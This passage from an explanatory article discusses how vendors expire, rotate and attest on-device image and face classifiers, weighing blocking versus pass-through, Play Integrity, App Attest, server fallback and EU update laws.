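| Model expires | Phones without a working classifier | Phones with a broken model still in use |
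|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 24% |
| 90 days after release | 10% | 14% |
| 60 days after release | 12% | 12% |
| 30 days after release | 24% | 0% |

The two columns always add up to 24%, so the vendor's choice of expiry date only changes how those phones are split between them. The vendor also has to guess how long attackers need to break a model. If they needed seven days instead of 30, an expiry date that removed every broken model would switch off the classifier on 81% of the fleet.

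The device's clock is another weak point. It can be wrong, as on the wildlife camera, and an owner can set it back to keep an expired model working. An app can limit this by storing the latest date it has seen in a signed message from the vendor and rejecting any earlier clock reading. That works only if the device sometimes goes online and the owner can't erase the stored date.

Expiry can also help an attacker. The expiry dates in The Update Framework let a device detect that someone is blocking its updates, but an expired model stops working. If an expired filter lets everything through, an attacker can disable it by blocking updates until it expires or by setting the device's clock forward.

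### Blocking everything or letting everything through

When a safety filter expires, the app has to either blur every photograph or show them all, and both options are bad.

Suppose a messaging app has a million users, and 10% of them have phones that cannot run the current image filter. Each of these 100,000 phones receives 100 photographs a month from strangers. Five are explicit, and the sender has altered one of those five to get past the old model. For simplicity, the old model makes no other mistakes, and the altered photograph does not fool the new one. The monthly totals for the 100,000 phones are:

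| What the vendor does | Explicit photographs shown without a warning | Harmless photographs blurred | Photographs sent to the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the old model | 100,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Lets the model expire and shows everything | 500,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Lets the model expire and blurs everything | 0 | 9.5 million | 0 |
| Classifies the photographs on a server | 0 | 0 | 10 million |

Showing everything is five times worse than keeping the old model, because the old model still catches unaltered explicit photographs. If attackers targeted these phones and altered all five photographs, expiry would be just as bad as keeping the old model.

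Disabling an outdated filter can have two advantages over leaving it running. Guyomard and colleagues altered harmless images so that SafetyCore would blur them, and a disabled filter would not blur those images. An outdated filter can also give users false confidence, and they may take more care if the app tells them that the filter has expired. But the app could show the same warning and keep the old model running.

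Blurring everything protects users only as long as they take the blur seriously. In this example, 95 of every 100 blurred photographs are harmless, so many people would probably start tapping through the warnings without thinking. For this kind of filter, keeping the old model with a clear warning seems better than either form of expiry.

The answer is different when the classifier's result grants access to something. A bank that cannot trust a face check can refuse to open the account and ask the customer to visit a branch. This is inconvenient, but it doesn't give a fraudster an account. The bank also has a server that can make the decision.

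### How a server can learn which model ran

The simplest method is for the app to report its model's version number. This is enough for honest users who are behind on updates, but a fraudster can change the app so that it reports a newer version.

Attestation makes this harder. It gives the server a signed statement about the software on the device. On Android, the bank could use Play Integrity, a Google service that apps call to get a verdict about the app and the phone:

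1. The bank's server sends the app a random value that it will accept only once.
2. The app loads the face model's weights into memory, calculates their hash and runs the model on that same copy. If it hashed the file and then opened it again, a fraudster could swap the file in between.
3. The app puts the weights' hash, the result of the face check and the random value into its request to the bank, then calculates a hash of the whole request.
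4. The app gives the request's hash to Play Integrity and gets back a token that contains it.
5. The app sends the request and the token to the bank.
6. The server decrypts the token. It checks that the token is recent and belongs to this request, that Google Play recognises the app, and that the app's version and the phone's condition meet the bank's rules.
7. The server looks up the weights' hash in its list of permitted models and accepts or rejects the result.

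Google supplies the evidence about the app and the phone in step 6, but the evidence about the model in step 7 comes only from the app. According to Google's *Integrity verdicts*, a verdict has sections on the request, the app, the device, the user's account and other apps that are running, but none on machine-learning models. The request's hash shows that nobody changed the weights' hash on its way to the server, but it doesn't show that the app calculated the weights' hash correctly.

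If the model is inside the app package and Google Play recognises the app, the server can tell from the app's version number which model came with it. A model that the app downloads separately can change while the app's version stays the same, so the server needs the model's hash. If the model is in a system service, the app normally can't read the weights and has to rely on what the service reports about itself.

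In the stronger design from the earlier bank example, the phone's trusted execution environment (TEE) runs the model and signs the result. If the TEE also hashed the weights, its signature could cover the weights, the input and the result.

### What Play Integrity proves about the phone

The basic label for a trustworthy phone means the app is running on a genuine Android device certified by Google. On Android 13 and later, it also requires hardware-backed proof that the boot loader is locked and that the phone started a certified version of Android. A phone gets no label if Google finds signs that someone has taken full control of the system or is interfering with the app as it runs. These checks make it harder to fake the weights' hash, though an attack that Google fails to detect would still succeed.

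A "strong" label also requires security updates from the past year for every part of the system, but only on Android 13 and later. Google promotes the label as a way to find unpatched devices (Android Developers Blog, 2025), but it is a poor guide to a model's age. The Android 13 phone in the earlier example received its last system update in October 2025, so it would fail this test in December 2026 even though it got the new classifier through a system service within eight days. A phone on Android 12 could pass with no recent update. Google therefore advises developers to check the Android version as well.

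The requirement for recent updates took effect in May 2025. Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* estimates that it reduced the number of strong verdicts on those versions of Android by about 14.5% on average, though apps whose users have older phones may have seen a larger drop. This gives a rough idea of how many people a company could turn away by requiring a strong verdict.

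Play Integrity returns a verdict, and developers decide whether to block the user. Google's *Overview of the Play Integrity API* recommends collecting verdicts before acting on them, to see how many users a new rule would affect. It also recommends a range of responses, such as allowing an action with limits, because a simple yes or no is easier for attackers to imitate. Developers also need a plan for outages. The service allows an app 10,000 requests a day unless the developer asks for more, and it works only on devices with Google Play.

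Some services already enforce a minimum app version this way. The German Federal Ministry of the Interior has published rules for a digital identity wallet under which the server checks that the app's version is in the supported range. Phones with Android 13 or later also need the strong label. The ministry proposes accepting a token only if its timestamp is within −1 to +5 minutes of the server's time. This could mean up to one minute ahead of the server's clock and five minutes behind it, or the reverse. The ministry stresses that the server's time has to be accurate.

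### What App Attest proves

With App Attest, Apple's equivalent, the app asks the system to create a key pair in the Secure Enclave, a protected part of the chip. Apple checks the device and certifies the key, and the developer's server stores the public half. The app can then sign each request with the private half, which stays on the device. Apple's *Validating apps that connect to your server* lists the checks the server should make, including that the signature matches, the request contains the server's one-time challenge and a counter has risen since the last request.

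That counter, unlike a rollback counter, tracks signed requests so that nobody can resend an old one. It rises with each request, whether the phone runs the newest model or one from two years ago.

The app chooses what goes into the signed request, so it can include a hash of the model's weights. As on Android, the signature shows that the hash came from a genuine copy of the app on a genuine device. It does not independently prove which weights produced the result.

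Until this year, App Attest did not report the app's version either. Apple's *Secure your apps with App Attest* (2026) adds the app's version for iOS 27 and later, along with how the app reached the device, for example through the App Store or a test programme. Phones that have not updated to iOS 27 are more likely to have an outdated app or model, but they cannot supply the attested version. A server that requires it would refuse all of these phones, including those with the newest app and model.

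A compromised iPhone can also produce valid attestations for altered apps on other devices. To help detect this, Apple gives developers an approximate count of the keys that one device has certified for their app over the past 30 days. A high count is a reason to investigate, but reinstalling the app or restoring the phone also creates new keys. Apple advises developers to restrict suspicious users and monitor them more closely before blocking anyone.

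### Who gets refused

Suppose the bank has a million customers with the same update habits as the example fleet, and its server rejects any face model released more than 30 days ago. At any given time, about 240,000 customers have a model that is too old. Roughly 140,000 of them can fix this by updating when the app asks them to. The other 100,000 have phones that cannot run a newer version, so they lose the face check until they buy another phone.

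In return, an attack on an old model no longer works indefinitely, and a fraudster can't avoid a new model by declining the update. If attackers need 30 days to break each version, they won't have broken any model the bank still accepts, but if they need only seven days, they have more than three weeks to use each attack.

Refusing unsupported phones burdens honest owners of cheap phones more than well-funded fraudsters. Fraudsters can buy a supported phone as a business expense, while a customer who keeps a phone for six years because money is short can't afford to replace it. A bank could reduce this burden by letting people with old phones check their balance and make small payments, and requiring a branch visit only to open an account or transfer a large sum.

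A minimum version can also become an excuse for neglecting customers whose phones can't run the new model. If the bank raised the face model's memory requirement and then refused every phone that fell short, its statistics would show a fully updated fleet. The bank should therefore keep the customers it refuses in the count.

### Forced updates

A forced update applies a minimum version to the whole app. The old app won't open, or its server rejects its requests, until the user installs the new one. This works well on phones whose owners have just put off the update. But it can be disproportionate for replacing a small classifier, since someone could lose access to all their messages because a scam filter was five weeks old.

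The vendor has to build an expiry or minimum-version check into the app before it needs to use one. Copies released without the check will keep opening, and an owner with enough skill can remove it from copies that have it. A server's refusal to work with outdated models is harder to avoid.

The vendor could also install updates without asking, but European law will restrict this for security updates. According to the European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025), consumer products should normally install these automatically, but users must have an easy way to switch this off and to postpone an update. If the user then fails to install it, the manufacturer is not responsible under the Act. The right to postpone an update does not clearly include continued use of an online service in the meantime.

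### Sending the decision to a server

With server fallback, up-to-date phones classify photographs themselves and outdated phones send them to the vendor. The owner of an old phone gets the newest model without installing anything. The vendor can also count queries and block anyone who seems to be testing an attack.

Running the model on a server for outdated phones doesn't keep it secret if new phones run the same one. An attacker can still extract it from a new phone, build an attack and send the result to someone whose photographs go through the server. The fallback protects outdated phones as well as prompt updating would, which is the most rotation can offer. A separate model that runs only on the server would be harder to copy.

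Running the new model on a server for people with old phones would reduce their privacy. In the image-filter example, 10 million photographs a month would leave the phones of the 10% of users who could not run the new model, while everyone else's stayed private. If WhatsApp did this for scam detection, it would undo end-to-end encryption for those users. The vendor would at least need the user's consent, and it would still need a rule for when the phone is offline.

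### Laws that require years of updates

All four measures are easier to justify when fewer devices are outdated, and two European laws should reduce that number. According to the European Commission's *Smartphones and tablets*, EU ecodesign rules have applied since 20 June 2025 to mobile phones and tablets that companies put on the EU market, and they require operating system upgrades to remain available for at least five years after the last unit of a model goes on the market. If a maker puts the last unit of a model on the market in June 2027, upgrades must remain available until at least June 2032.

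iFixit's *Ecodesign for Smartphones Now in Effect* reports that makers have four months to deliver security updates after their release and six months for updates that add functions. Four months is slow for rotation. If attackers need 30 days to break a model, one that arrives in a system update after four months has already been broken for about three.

The rules also don't guarantee a new version of Android. Regulation 2023/1670 (European Union, 2023) allows phone makers to offer either the latest system version or updates to the one installed when sales ended. A phone could stay on Android 16 for five years, receive every update the law requires and still not meet the requirements of a new on-device model.

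It is less clear whether makers must produce updates at all. A draft of the regulation published by the Council of the European Union says that makers may offer updates voluntarily or because other EU law requires them, and that users should keep receiving "such updates" free of charge. One could read this as requiring makers to share existing updates but not to create new ones.

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, reaches further because it covers software as well as hardware. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, and most other duties begin on 11 December 2027. Under Article 13, they must handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected period of use if that is shorter. They must keep each security update available for at least ten years after release. They must also show buyers the month and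 year support ends and, where technically feasible, have the product notify them when that date arrives.

One provision that directly affects fragmented fleets lets a manufacturer fix only the latest version of its software if users of older versions can move to it free and without paying to adapt their hardware. An app developer that drops support for Android 10 could hardly meet that condition for users who would have to buy a new phone. On a plain reading, the developer would have to keep securing the older version until its support period ended.

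Neither law does anything for a person who bought the example phone in 2022, and neither makes anyone install an update.

### Whether the laws cover models

The ecodesign rules concern operating system updates. An update could deliver a model inside the system image, but the duty to update the system does not include a duty to retrain the model.

The Cyber Resilience Act is harder to interpret. Its definition of software covers only "computer code". A draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) says this generally means machine code or source code. Model weights are numbers that code reads, so a file of weights on its own may not count as software.

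The app around the model does count as a product under the Act if users download and install it on a phone, according to *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary of the final guidance. The Act defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness or flaw of the product that a cyber threat can exploit. A known way to get past an app's scam filter could therefore qualify, even if the weakness lies in the weights. The Act also has an article on products that are high-risk AI systems, so products under the Act can clearly contain AI.

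No court has settled the question. The draft guidance left the relationship between the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) and the EU's AI Act to possible later guidance. The Commission approved the final text of the guidance on 27 July 2026, but it takes effect only after formal adoption in all EU languages and will not be binding, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA*.

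If the Act does cover weaknesses in models, a vendor that retrains monthly probably would not have to repeat its conformity assessment each time. A security update normally doesn't require a new assessment if it keeps the product's purpose and adds no new risks. But the Act would not require monthly retraining. Manufacturers have to respond to vulnerabilities according to the risk, and the Commission's examples of acceptable remedies include telling users how to disable the affected feature. A vendor might therefore comply by switching off the classifier on old phones, which would leave their owners without the filter.
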